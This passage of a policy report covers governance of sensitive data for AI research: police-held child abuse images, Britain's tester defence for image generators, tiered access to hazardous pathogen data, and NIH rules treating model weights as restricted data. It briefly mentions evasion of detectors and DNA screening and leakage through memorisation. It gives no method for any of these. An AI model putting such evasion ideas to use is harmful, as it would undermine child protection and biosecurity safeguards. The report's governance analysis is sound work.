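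Used on its own, the model would give officers many false alarms to look through. It was good at recognising abuse images in RCPD but often flagged harmless ones, and most images on an ordinary seized computer are harmless. Coelho and colleagues' suggestion that it could immediately pick out suspect images is therefore too optimistic. Their more modest suggestion, combining room recognition with other signals such as age estimates, is more convincing.

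The team reports an RCPD score of 65.40%, plus or minus 0.16 points. The margin comes from repeating the test 10,000 times with different random selections from the same images, so it does not measure how much the score might differ on another police force's collection.

### What the researchers could not inspect

Researchers normally look at the images their model gets wrong, but Coelho and colleagues could not open the files. They guessed that the model confused ordinary pictures of people with abuse because some of the pictures contained nudity, and that it mixed up drawings with documents because some documents were handwritten. Both explanations are plausible but unverified.

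The team also could not tell whether an apparent mistake was the model's or the labeller's. Only one officer labelled the 374 rooms, and a child's room can look much like a bedroom. Ordinarily, a second person would label some of the images to measure how often people disagree. Here that would have meant asking another officer to look at abuse images, and the team was reluctant to add to a workload that already damages investigators' mental health.

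One member of the team, João Macedo, works for the Federal Police, which probably made it easier to choose a useful test and interpret the results. An outside group sending in a program would not have a colleague there.

### Who may hold the trained weights

Coelho and colleagues avoided training on real images because a model may later reveal some of what it learned from them. Training methods that protect privacy reduce this risk, but a model trained with them can still leak general facts about the dataset. Coelho and colleagues also say that the British government prohibits anyone, including police, from training models on its Child Abuse Image Database, which holds millions of files from police investigations.

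The team argues that police forces can share the room model without leaking sensitive data, because its weights come only from lawful photographs. This is true of the weights, but the examples need separate protection. If a force sent the model with the number lists for its own abuse images, the recipient would hold data derived from those images. It is safer to share only the model and let each force supply its own examples.

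Keeping real images out of training can make a detector less accurate. Caetano and colleagues cite a study in which a widely used pornography detector scored 77.5% on police images, while a model trained on such images scored 85.5%, making about a third fewer mistakes. A police force could train such a model and keep it inside its own systems, but giving the weights to a university or a company would be harder to justify without good evidence that the weights don't retain images. Testing them for memorised images would again fall to the police.

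A detector can also be misused, even if it has memorised nothing. It only labels images, but someone could use it to search a large collection for abuse images or to check whether a generator was producing them. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) describes researchers withholding a set of photographs they had labelled as showing children, so that offenders could not use it for validation. Offenders with a copy of a platform's detector could also alter images until it missed them, as with the malware classifiers in the first section.

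### How detection tools reach platforms

Companies that host users' pictures need detectors but not the illegal images used to build them. Thorn, an American non-profit organisation, supplies companies with Safer, a product that matches known images and uses a classifier to flag possible new ones. Thorn deals with each customer directly instead of posting the classifier's weights publicly. This is more restrictive than S2W's gated release of DarkBERT, since Thorn's customers are companies that moderate uploads, which have an obvious use for the tool and a reputation to lose.

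The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images and has them taken down, offers small businesses a tool for matching known images, called *Image Intercept*. Ofcom, Britain's internet regulator, has extended its hash-matching rules to more sites, including pornography services, according to the IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*.

The British border force uses a similar method. It can scan a traveller's phone for files in the Child Abuse Image Database in about 15 seconds, and the officer gets an alert without seeing the picture. The scan misses anything that isn't in the database, including newly made images.

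### Britain's defence for authorised testers

Developers of image generators have a different problem, because testing whether a model can produce abuse images may require producing one, which is a crime. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, dated 12 November 2025, says that the law blocked companies from such testing or exposed them to serious legal risk, so they could not tell when their safeguards failed.

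The need is growing. The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, according to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet. The percentage increase given there implies that it identified 13 the year before. The charity also found a web page with links to models that offenders had adapted to imitate 128 named victims. In the first half of 2026, it found more AI-generated abuse images than in all of 2025.

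On the day of the memorandum, ministers announced an amendment to let authorised bodies test models without committing an offence. An earlier version of the bill already allowed some testing for abuse images. The amendment extended this to extreme pornography and intimate images shared or made without consent. *L Hanson to L Davies of Gower*, a minister's letter to another member of the House of Lords, says the amendment would also cover models that give advice on grooming children.

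The bill became law on 29 April 2026, and the testing provisions, sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, came into force on 29 June. But section 111 only lets the Secretary of State create the defence through regulations, and the government does not appear to have made any by early December 2026. Until it does, section 111 does not protect a company that generates an illegal image during a test.

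The Act doesn't list who can be authorised or what qualifications they need. The Secretary of State will decide, and the memorandum says testers could include government staff. Ministers also had technology companies and child safety charities in mind, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025) names the IWF as a possible tester.

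Most of the safeguards also depend on the regulations. Section 111 allows them to:

- attach conditions to an authorisation
- change, suspend or withdraw it
- make breaking a condition a crime punishable by a fine
- charge fees to recover the government's costs

Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but they will not vote on individual authorisations. The government planned an expert group to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks of illegal images and support testers' wellbeing, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025).

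Sensible conditions would cover where testers run a model, who sees its output, how soon they delete it and who checks the logs, but the Act does not require any of these. The government left out the details because AI changes quickly. That is a fair reason, but it means nobody can yet judge how safe the testing will be.

Section 111 does not oblige anyone to test a model or submit one for testing, although MLex described it as imposing new obligations on developers. It covers only tests of whether technology can create prohibited material or was made for that purpose, so a British researcher who wants to train or test a detector on real abuse images would still need an arrangement with the police.

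Researchers can test safeguards on a harmless substitute for illegal content. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses* used a child wearing glasses. This makes the test lawful, but a safeguard might behave differently with real abuse images. Another approach avoids generating pictures. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), supported by Britain's AI Security Institute, concerns examining the weights of small add-on files to recognise those that adapt image generators to make abuse images.

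### Costs, and what the people running such systems reply

Sending code to the police slows research down. A researcher with an ordinary dataset can find an error, fix it and rerun the test the same afternoon. With RCPD, each new run on the real images takes an officer's time, and so does each new set of labels. This encourages researchers to do nearly everything on public data and use the police images only for a final test. By then, a poor choice of public data is hard to correct.

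Few research groups get to run their code on real abuse images. Caetano and colleagues list 13 datasets containing such images, mostly from partnerships between researchers and a local police force, and 11 of them appear in only one study. *Detecting sexually explicit content* (2024) describes a similar partnership in Poland, where experts at a public hotline agency collect and label images that internet users report. Two such projects can compare their detectors directly only if the custodian of one dataset agrees to run the other project's code.

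RCPD has been used in more studies, seven in total. Its makers published the technical details and a police contact so that other researchers could submit tools. But Macedo is an author of at least six of the seven studies, so the benchmark has mostly served one group of collaborators. Outsiders can ask to use it, but there is little sign that many have.

They also can't reproduce the results independently, because only the police can repeat the part of the work that matters most to investigators. Anyone can repeat the public part, since Coelho and colleagues published their code and training photographs, and training took less than two days on average on one modest chip.

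Coelho and colleagues reply that the barriers are necessary, and that common public tests for tasks such as recognising rooms or estimating age would make studies easier to compare. Such tests would help, but their results show how much worse a model can perform on police images than on public photographs.

Caetano and colleagues offer a more direct remedy. They produced two kinds of abstract description from the 1,630 RCPD images that contain people. One lists objects and their relations, such as a cup in front of a person, using a fixed vocabulary with no terms specific to abuse. The other records the positions of up to 17 points on each person's body. The team checked the descriptions by hand for explicit content and for anything that might let someone reconstruct an image.

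A classifier using both kinds was right 75.3% of the time and caught 75% of the abuse images. It would miss too many to work alone. Other researchers can now compare methods on the same data and examine individual mistakes in abstract form. Access is gated, although Caetano and colleagues call the dataset publicly accessible. Applicants must give their institution and purpose and agree to a use policy written with legal and police experts. After the download, the release relies on users keeping the same kind of promise as the Cambridge archive does.

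My Pictures Matter, an Australian project, collects childhood photographs from consenting adults to help train detectors for the Australian Federal Police. Nina Lewis, who leads the project, said in the force's *AFP launches call to action to help combat child sexual abuse* that Monash University owns and manages the dataset, and that police who use it face the same accountability measures as the researchers. The project avoids the lack of consent that comes with scraped photographs of children, but ordinary childhood pictures can't show how a detector performs on abuse imagery.

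Caetano and colleagues mention no breach of the RCPD arrangement and no independent audit of it. Researchers hold no images and so cannot leak them, which is a stronger protection than any contract. The remaining risks are mostly inside the police force, where an officer might misuse access or miss something hidden in a returned file. An outside auditor could check the access logs and a sample of the returned files without opening any images.

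## Hazardous biological data: withholding, tiers and outside custodians

The Brazilian police can keep their images from researchers because the law already makes copies scarce. Virus genomes are much easier to get, since biologists have long published them so that other laboratories can develop tests and vaccines. A developer worried about what a model might learn from them can leave them out of its own training data, but can't stop anyone else from using them. Scientists have more control over hazardous data before they publish it. A team led by Microsoft used that control to give its riskiest files to an outside custodian, and a group of biosecurity researchers wants governments to sort new pathogen data into levels of hazard.

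### What Evo 2's makers left out

The Arc Institute in California and several partner organisations trained Evo 2 to predict the next letter of a genome from the letters before it, much as a language model predicts the next word in a text. The training data was about 9 trillion base pairs from every domain of life, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*. The model learned patterns shaped by natural selection, so a biologist can use it to estimate what a mutation will do.

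Evo 2's developers excluded from its training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes all animals and plants. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the model then did poorly at predicting how well human viruses with given mutations would function. ESM3, a model that generates proteins, also did noticeably worse on virus tests when its developers removed viral proteins. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that such filtering is effective and selective but that further training may undo it.

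Excluding such data left the models' desirable abilities intact, according to *Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Jassi Pannu, one of Bloomfield's co-authors. Whether that is true depends on who is using the model. A model that performs badly on human viruses is of little use to a vaccine researcher studying which mutations might help a virus escape immunity.

The exclusion was also one developer's choice. Only 3% of biological design tools had any safety measures in 2025, according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*. Outsiders also can't always tell what data a model was trained on. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that proprietary or state-controlled datasets make a model's abilities hard for others to judge.

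### A non-profit gatekeeper for a screening study

The Microsoft-led study *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025) found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins to evade the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. It also found that updating the software improved detection.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the team decided what to publish. The team followed the cybersecurity custom of keeping a flaw secret until a fix is ready, and waited until suppliers had widely adopted the updates. In cybersecurity, full publication might follow at that point, but the government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts the team consulted disagreed with one another. Some wanted everything public so that other scientists could reproduce the work and build on it, while others wanted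 restraint. The team published the paper but put its data and code behind an application process, so it evidently thought the updates had not removed all of the danger.

It gave the job of running that process to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation launched in 2024. IBBIS also makes free, open-source software for screening DNA orders, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. A request goes through four steps:

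1. The applicant tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and how they intend to use the material.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research.
3. An approved applicant signs an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms.
4. IBBIS provides the data or code.

The material is tiered by how much harm it could do. Microsoft only outlines the tiers, which run from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to critical software pipelines. Guarding the software most closely makes sense because working code can produce new results beyond those in a fixed dataset. The agreements are tailored to the user, so someone who wants only a summary may not have to accept the same terms as someone who wants the code.

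### What an outside custodian adds

S2W decides who gets DarkBERT and also sells products that use it, so it may have commercial reasons to refuse a rival. A scientist who controls access to their own data may be tempted to refuse a critic. IBBIS's committee has less reason to do either. It has some interests of its own, since Microsoft paid for the scheme and IBBIS makes screening software, but it is still a better judge of a critic's application than the scientists who did the study would be.

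An outside custodian can also outlast a research team. The Android Malware Genome Project stopped sharing its apps when its students graduated and resources ran short, and the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre is still looking for long-term funding. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment that is supposed to pay for storing and distributing the material "in perpetuity". Microsoft modelled the endowment on the One Hundred Year Study on AI at Stanford University, whose own endowment is meant to sustain it for as long as the university exists. If IBBIS can no longer do this, another trusted organisation is to take over.

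Microsoft doesn't give the size of the endowment, so outsiders can't judge how long it would last. Storage is cheap, but experts have to read each application, and their work gets harder if many people apply.

The arrangement also allows IBBIS to declassify material when the risks subside. This is valuable because secrecy rules tend to long outlast the reasons for them. However, Microsoft sets no review date and doesn't say what evidence would show that the risks had subsided. Widespread use of better screening software would be one sign, but the material could remain hazardous as long as some suppliers don't screen their orders.

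Like S2W, IBBIS can't recall a file once it has sent it out. But its review goes further than a check of institutional email addresses, because experts consider whether the research is relevant.

According to Microsoft, this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access for managing hazardous information. Other scientists can check the study only if the committee approves them. A sceptic from another field, such as a statistician, might struggle to show that their work is relevant to biosecurity.

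IBBIS does not appear to have published how many requests it has received, granted or refused. Even without names, these numbers could help outsiders judge whether the committee is too lenient or is blocking the replication that the scheme was designed to allow. The number of approved users would also roughly indicate how many copies are in circulation.

There is better evidence that scientists will deposit material. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, a 2026 follow-up to the Science study, calls its supplementary data a potential information hazard and tells readers to request them from IBBIS. But the paper builds on its authors' earlier work, so the team was returning to a custodian it already knew. A laboratory with no connection to the first study might not want to hand over its data.

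### Five levels for new pathogen data

IBBIS holds material whose owners chose to restrict it. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) argues for rules that would cover every laboratory. According to *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026), the idea came out of a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed the risks of recombinant DNA.

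In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, which sets out the levels, Bloomfield and colleagues say only that researchers endorsed controls on data to prevent harmful uses of AI. Axios overstated this support when it reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework, because someone could agree with such controls and still object to these particular levels.

The argument for controlling data is that many people can now get computing power and code, but producing good laboratory data on viruses takes money and expertise. Restricting that data could therefore make it harder to build a dangerous model, even for someone who had everything else. It could also make open models safer to release, because people who downloaded one would have more trouble getting the data needed to retrain it for harm.

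The proposal has five biosecurity data levels (BDLs). Their names resemble the biosafety levels of physical laboratories, but the two systems are unrelated, so work in a high-security laboratory does not automatically produce data with a high BDL.

| Level | Example data | Access rule | Main technical checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All biological data not listed below | Open, with optional monitoring | None required |
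| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access | Audit logs, download limits, a record of the user's purpose |
| BDL-2 | Data on which species an animal virus can infect, or how long it survives in the environment | Accredited identity | The above, plus hardware keys and watermarks |
| BDL-3 | Data on how human viruses spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use | The above, inside an enclave |
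| BDL-4 | Similar data on variants more dangerous than the known natural virus | Pre-screening | The above, with facial recognition and records of where data came from |

Almost all data would stay at BDL-0, with restrictions on an estimated 1%, according to Cognitive Revolution. Bloomfield and colleagues give the access rules only as short labels and don't explain, for example, how the "pre-screening" at BDL-4 would differ from the approval of uses at BDL-3.

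Scientists would classify their experimental data before collecting it, ideally with a simple tool. An institutional or regional committee would then review the classification by a fixed deadline. A new Pathogen Data Board, independent of the agencies that fund research, would write the rules and would itself examine the most worrying kinds of experiment. Scientists could appeal to a neutral body.

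These details are meant to avoid problems with earlier oversight. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) can take months to consider requests for genetic data, and scientists have complained that some of their decisions seem arbitrary and are nearly impossible to appeal. The NIH has also written many of the rules for research it funds, so Bloomfield and colleagues want a board that neither funds scientists nor is hostile to them.

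They also criticise existing rules for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", a vague question that people can answer differently. But their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 use the same phrase, applied to what an AI system might learn. They say the Board would turn these definitions into objective rules that name the virus families, types of data and quantities covered. Until someone writes those rules, two committees could easily put the same dataset at different levels.

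### Untested assumptions and unfinished tools

The order of the levels is based on the assumption that functional data matter most. These are laboratory measurements of what a virus or one of its proteins does, rather than the sequence of the virus's genome. The argument is that cells and bodies are too complicated for a model to work out from sequences alone how easily a virus will spread.

That may be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if models can learn enough from large amounts of simple data. Their main experimental evidence comes from leaving out or adding viral sequences and proteins, most of which they would put at BDL-1, the least restricted of the controlled levels. The case for much stricter rules at BDL-3 and BDL-4 is plausible but rests more on theory. They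 call for experiments that train models with and without particular datasets, which would be the right way to settle the question.

Several proposed safeguards are also not ready. A watermark, a hidden identifier in the data, could help investigators trace a leak, but it is hard to make one that survives editing or laboratory work. Custodians could plant decoys, fake records that raise an alarm when someone opens them, but a carelessly made decoy might end up in an honest scientist's analysis. Another technique would hide data even from the people who run the computers, but Bloomfield and colleagues say that doing this throughout a research project may be impossible.

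The simpler safeguards would probably help more at first. Download limits make it slower to steal a whole collection, and hardware keys make a stolen password less useful. Custodians could adopt both without waiting for new research.

### What would happen to trained models

As the first section described, researchers could not take away the weights of a model trained in an enclave on the most hazardous data. The enclave would also have to prevent people from extracting training data from a model. For models that can leave the enclave, the custodian could require safety tests beforehand, list uses the developer must rule out, and make the developer agree to safeguards for the public version.

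Bloomfield and colleagues don't say which levels count as high-hazard for this purpose. They probably mean BDL-3 and BDL-4, since the proposal requires enclaves only for those two. Approved users could apparently copy BDL-1 and BDL-2 data to their own computers and train models there. A custodian could control those models only through a contract, as the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre tries to do with models trained on its archives.

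A model that can't leave an enclave could still be useful. Vaccine researchers could log in, ask it about a new variant and take out the answer after an output check, much as with hosted access. Checking each answer separately might not be enough, because someone who exported a very large number of answers could use them to train an imitation of the model. It would be sensible to apply the download limits proposed for data to a model's answers too.

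The NIH has already had to decide whether model weights count as restricted data, and the next section looks at what it chose.

### Whether the levels would slow pandemic research

In the post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher who admires the proposal asks how its levels would have worked early in the pandemic. Scientists around the world needed data on the virus immediately, and the levels might have covered much of it.

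Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant, ongoing outbreak, because sharing that data quickly can save many lives. This exemption would have worked for most of the COVID-19 pandemic, since the outbreak was clearly significant.

The exemption would have been less certain to apply at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers posted the first genome of SARS-CoV-2 on 11 January 2020, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January. If the exemption had depended on such a declaration, the restrictions would have applied for those 19 days, when laboratories were designing the first tests. The genome would have been at BDL-1, so scientists could probably have obtained it, but some would have lost time applying. The Board could avoid this by letting a public-health agency lift the restrictions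 within hours on early evidence. The proposal doesn't specify who would decide or how quickly.

An exemption also doesn't help with research done between outbreaks. Scientists can respond faster to a new virus if they have already studied its relatives, but data on those relatives would still be restricted. Anything that laboratories publish under an exemption also stays public after the outbreak ends, so a long pandemic could make public a lot of data that the levels would otherwise restrict.

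### Who might lose access

Open sharing has helped scientists who lack specialist skills or powerful computers. Rosetta Commons (2025), a community of protein-design researchers, said in a submission to the US government that sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face had sped up its field and brought in researchers from many other disciplines. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), from the American engineering biology consortium EBRC, asks for restrictions in proportion to the risk, because design tools could be important for vaccines, farming and new materials.

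The proposers reply partly that most biologists would notice no change, since most data would stay open. For the rest, they want Congress to pay for an enclave that small laboratories could use, with fees helping to cover its running costs. Federal funding would cover the cost of building the enclave, but a fee that is trivial for a large company could still exclude a small university.

Restricted access can sometimes let more people use a tool or dataset, as the first section noted about hosted models. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) makes the same point about biological tools, and Rosetta Commons says web servers have helped researchers who lacked computing power. Much biological data is already not open. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) describes American biological data as highly siloed and hard to combine, and proposes managed access as part of the solution.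 *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* also presents secure, tiered data sharing as a way to broaden researchers' access.

These arguments are convincing for data that a company or agency would otherwise keep to itself, but they don't apply to data that a laboratory would have posted publicly. In that case, a login and an application form can only add delay, which is likely to be longest for people without a well-known institution behind them. A fixed deadline for decisions and a right of appeal would help, especially if foreign scientists could use them too. Bloomfield and colleagues don't say whether the American enclave would admit foreign scientists.

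### Data that are already public

Another objection is that the restrictions come too late, because public databases already hold large numbers of viral sequences that anyone could have copied. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this and would apply their rules only to newly created data. That avoids a hopeless attempt to recall files from the internet and lets scientists keep access to data they already use.

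It also means that the levels could do little about models trained or retrained on existing sequences. They would matter more if future data are much better for training than today's data. That seems likely for functional data, since laboratories are learning to measure the effects of many mutations at once. Bloomfield and colleagues also say that a shortage of high-quality, standardised datasets has slowed progress in biological models. If sequences alone are enough for training, the restrictions would slow researchers down and provide much less protection.

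Laboratories in other countries could also publish the same kinds of data. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that their framework will work in the long run only if every nation with significant biological research adopts similar rules. If only the United States adopted such rules, they might still delay misuse, but they would put American scientists at a disadvantage once similar data appeared elsewhere.

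### Government action in 2026

The Trump administration was encouraging scientists to build larger datasets. Its Genesis Mission, announced in late 2025, aims to speed up research by training AI systems on massive scientific datasets, according to Axios. This need not conflict with the proposed levels. A government that pays for new data can set conditions before collection begins, and Bloomfield and colleagues want scientists to classify their work at that stage.

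Policy specialists continued to press for rules. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report published in August, makes separate recommendations on governing biological data, AI tools and orders for synthetic DNA. In October, Raj Panjabi argued in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026) that voluntary safeguards were not enough, and called for clear triggers that would make the government act before a crisis.

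The NIH proposed a new biosafety policy on 19 August and took comments until 19 October. NIH (2026) says the policy would replace its nearly 50-year-old guidelines on recombinant and synthetic DNA and extend oversight to all biohazards, while reducing paperwork for low-risk research. It would also strengthen the biosafety committees at research institutions. The draft mainly covers how laboratories handle biohazards, not who may train a model on the resulting data.

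Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the NIH could write the first rules on data if Congress is slow to act. The agency issued guidelines on genetic engineering in the 1970s without waiting for a law, but they bind only institutions that accept NIH grants. An NIH rule on pathogen data could have the same gap, leaving a privately funded company free to collect hazardous data, train a model on them and publish both.

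## NIH genomic data: when model weights count as restricted data

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets approved scientists download genetic data about hundreds of thousands of people. In March 2025 it decided that a generative AI model trained on those data is restricted too, so scientists who must delete the data at the end of a project must also delete the model. This rule is easier to apply than the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's term about carelessly published models, because nobody has to judge whether a model might leak its training data. But it relies on users to keep their word, and the NIH already knew from a case involving children's data that some users break it.

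### How a researcher gets the data

The NIH maintains or supports 28 repositories of human genomic data and restricts access to 21 of them, according to *Human Genomic Data* (2025), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office. Researchers remove names and similar identifiers before they deposit data. The NIH may still restrict a dataset because participants agreed only to certain kinds of research, because it covers something sensitive such as illegal behaviour, or because someone might be able to identify the participants.

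Judge White, in *Pesta v. Cleveland State Univ. et al* (2025), a federal appeals court's opinion in a case described below, explained how applications work. The main steps are:

1. A professor or senior scientist submits a data access request, which describes the project and names the data it needs.
2. The scientist's institution authorises the request and accepts the Data Use Certification, the NIH's data use agreement.
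3. A data access committee checks that the project fits what the participants consented to, and considers whether it could harm a group of people through discrimination.
4. Approved users download the data. They may use them only for the project they described, may not pass them to anyone the request doesn't cover, and must report a breach within 24 hours.
5. Each year they report on their work and apply to renew their access.
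6. When the project ends, they file a close-out report and destroy the data.

The NIH received about 47,200 requests in the 2023 fiscal year, or nearly 190 per working day, and approved around 78%. Its committees can compare a proposal with the participants' consent forms, but at that volume they can do little to check whether an applicant is telling the truth. After approval, most repositories work as a gated release.

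### Weights as a data derivative

The agreement also covers data derivatives, which users produce from the restricted data, such as a dataset in which software has filled in missing parts of people's genomes. The NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, a notice released on 28 March 2025, put generative models and their parameters in the same category. Approved users may still train a model if the NIH has approved that use of the data, but they may share it only with collaborators who are also approved users, and they may not keep it after the project closes.

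The NIH also told researchers not to paste restricted data into a public AI tool, because that would pass the data to an outsider.

Two months later, the NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) explained that models may memorise and leak their training data. The agency called its rule a temporary pause and asked the public for ways to reduce the risk. It was also interested in membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's data were in the training set. This can matter even if the model never reproduces a genome, because knowing that someone is in a dataset of people with schizophrenia reveals their diagnosis.

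The rule is simple, but it requires a laboratory to delete a model even if the model has memorised nothing, and the laboratory can't earn an exemption by testing. This is a reasonable precaution while researchers still disagree about how to test for memorisation, but it becomes harder to defend the longer the pause lasts.

The NIH did not define "generative model" in the notice, so a laboratory that trains a classifier, or a model that fills in missing letters of DNA, may not know whether the rule applies. The agency also did not mention a model's outputs. Restricting the weights would make little sense if the laboratory could still publish a million artificial genomes generated with them, because some might closely match those of real participants.

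### When a three-year project ends

Suppose an American university laboratory gets access to the genomes of 20,000 people in January 2024 to study heart disease. In 2025, with the NIH's approval, the laboratory trains a generative model on the genomes. The project is due to end in December 2026, and by then the model is useful.

If the laboratory closes the project, it has to delete both the genomes and the model. Deleting only the final weights would be risky, because training usually leaves intermediate versions and backups that could also contain memorised genomic data. The NIH's terms for software developers who use its repositories require them to destroy "all copies, versions, and data derivatives", and the laboratory would be wise to do the same. It can publish a paper about its findings, but it can't post the weights for readers to check those findings. A junior researcher who moves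 to another university can't take the model.

The laboratory can instead renew the project. The NIH's National Cancer Institute tells researchers that they may renew to keep using a model. Each renewal brings another annual report, so the NIH can regularly ask questions. But a laboratory with a good model has a reason never to end the project, and renewing also lets it keep the original genomes. A rule meant to prevent leaks could therefore leave more copies of the data on university computers for longer. The NIH could avoid this by letting laboratories delete the data and keep the model under supervision.

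A colleague at another university who wants the model has to join the work as a collaborator and become an approved user. A company that wants to turn it into a medical test faces a further obstacle if the participants did not agree to commercial research. The laboratory might keep the weights and use them to answer other scientists' questions, but the NIH didn't say whether this would count as sharing. Even if it did not count as sharing, the service would have to stop when the project closed.

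### Whether the pause still stands

Comments on the pause closed on 16 July 2025. The NIH had promised guidance on how researchers could keep and share models but appears not to have issued any, so the pause still seems to be in force more than a year after it began. The agency has since revised several related rules without replacing the pause. The NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026), issued in April, repeats the duty to destroy data derivatives but doesn't mention generative models.

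Most of the newer rules concern who can get the data and how securely they must store it. In April 2024 the NIH told its committees to reject new requests from "countries of concern", now China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. Such countries made about 7% of requests in the 2023 fiscal year, almost all from China, and the committees approved them about as often as other requests. The NIH told the GAO that the identities of a few applicants were in doubt, and that checking so many requests took too much work. In April 2025 the NIH barred institutions in those countries from its restricted repositories altogether.

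A ban based on location depends on reliably checking where applicants work. McIntire (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* that in 2024 a researcher in China obtained restricted data on American children by faking an affiliation with an American university. The NIH says it has made changes that will prevent this from happening again, but the article doesn't explain what they are.

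Standards that the NIH (2025) issued on 24 September required repositories to adopt a common process for reviewing requests from 1 November and common security rules from 25 February 2026. Users also have to protect the data according to NIST SP 800-171, a demanding federal security standard. In *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research*, Michelman (2026) describes Andrew Lynn, a neuroscientist at the University of Louisville who learned of the standard only when he went to download data for a new project. She reports that researchers have started to look for workarounds. The stricter standard could create new problems if those include relying on weaker data or on someone else's access.

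In December the NIH (2025) published a draft policy to extend access controls to more of the research it funds. Institutions would have to protect genomes, health records, scans of the face or head and several other kinds of data, even if they don't share them through a repository. They could generally post such data openly only if participants had explicitly agreed and the institution judged the risk very low. A website that only asks users to register would not count as controlled access. The draft has no rule for sharing generative models.

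The NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026) contains 142 responses. Susan Tapert, who helps lead large studies of adolescents at the University of California San Diego, supported protecting participants but objected to requiring the federal standard everywhere. She argued that the standard was designed for information that could affect national security, and that most of the NIH's restricted data don't identify anyone. Lucina Uddin of the University of California Los Angeles wrote that scientists with fewer resources could not easily meet the standard.

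The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) asked the NIH to support reproducible AI development inside controlled environments. If a laboratory trained its model in such an environment, the custodian could keep the weights after the project ended and let other approved scientists test them there. That would remove much of the conflict between protecting participants and checking published results.

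### How race researchers obtained children's data

The NIH's best-documented enforcement case began before the notice on generative models and involved ordinary data files. Bryan Pesta, then a professor at Cleveland State University, worked with a group that wanted to show that genes explain differences in average intelligence between races. The other members were not eligible for the NIH's data. Mainstream geneticists reject the group's work as biased and unscientific.

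Emails from a later lawsuit show that in March 2018 John Fuerst, a graduate student, told Pesta that a project on sex differences would be "a sneaky way" to get data for studying race, a subject they expected the NIH to refuse. Pesta's first request that April proposed to study sex differences, using data from about 9,500 children in Philadelphia. A second concerned ancestry and mental health, and a third concerned methods for calculating polygenic scores, which combine many genetic variants to predict a trait. The third mentioned intelligence, and Pesta later argued that it covered his research. White disagreed because the request proposed to compare methods, while the published work drew conclusions about race.

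Cleveland State knew more about Pesta's research plans than the NIH did. Eight days before his third request to the NIH, he had asked the university for a sabbatical to research why some groups of people are smarter than others. The university approved the sabbatical without objecting to the subject. If anyone there had compared the sabbatical application with the NIH request, they might have noticed that the descriptions differed.

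| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April to September 2018 | Pesta makes three requests for the Philadelphia data |
| 30 August 2019 | He and three others publish a paper on ancestry and intelligence |
| September 2019 | Outside scientists complain; the NIH orders him to stop work |
| 2020 | The NIH gives him data from a second study of children |
| May 2021 | The NIH finds violations and bans him for three years |
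| February 2022 | Cleveland State dismisses him |
| November 2025 | An appeals court rejects his claim that the university punished him for his views |

Scientists at other institutions noticed the misuse because they read the paper. The NIH then acted within weeks but took another 20 months to reach its findings. It concluded that Pesta had done research outside his second request, uploaded genetic data to an unapproved server in the Netherlands that predicts skin, hair and eye colour, and failed to report the paper when he renewed his access. Pesta admitted the upload was an oversight. He denied misleading the NIH and told McIntire that his research was sound and meant to help Black people.

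The delay did serious damage because the NIH went on treating Pesta as an applicant in good standing. It renewed his third request in December 2019. According to Derrington's *Open Science, Counterscience, and the Limits of Trust*, the NIH released data in 2020 from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which follows more than 11,000 children. The NIH did not answer when McIntire asked why it had approved this during the investigation. Members of the group have used the ABCD data in at least 16 papers. A rule against giving new data to anyone under investigation would probably have prevented this, and it would only have delayed an innocent researcher.

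Cleveland State learned in September 2019 that Pesta might have uploaded data to a foreign website, but when he applied for renewals, its staff still certified that he was following the rules. White said this was negligence at most.

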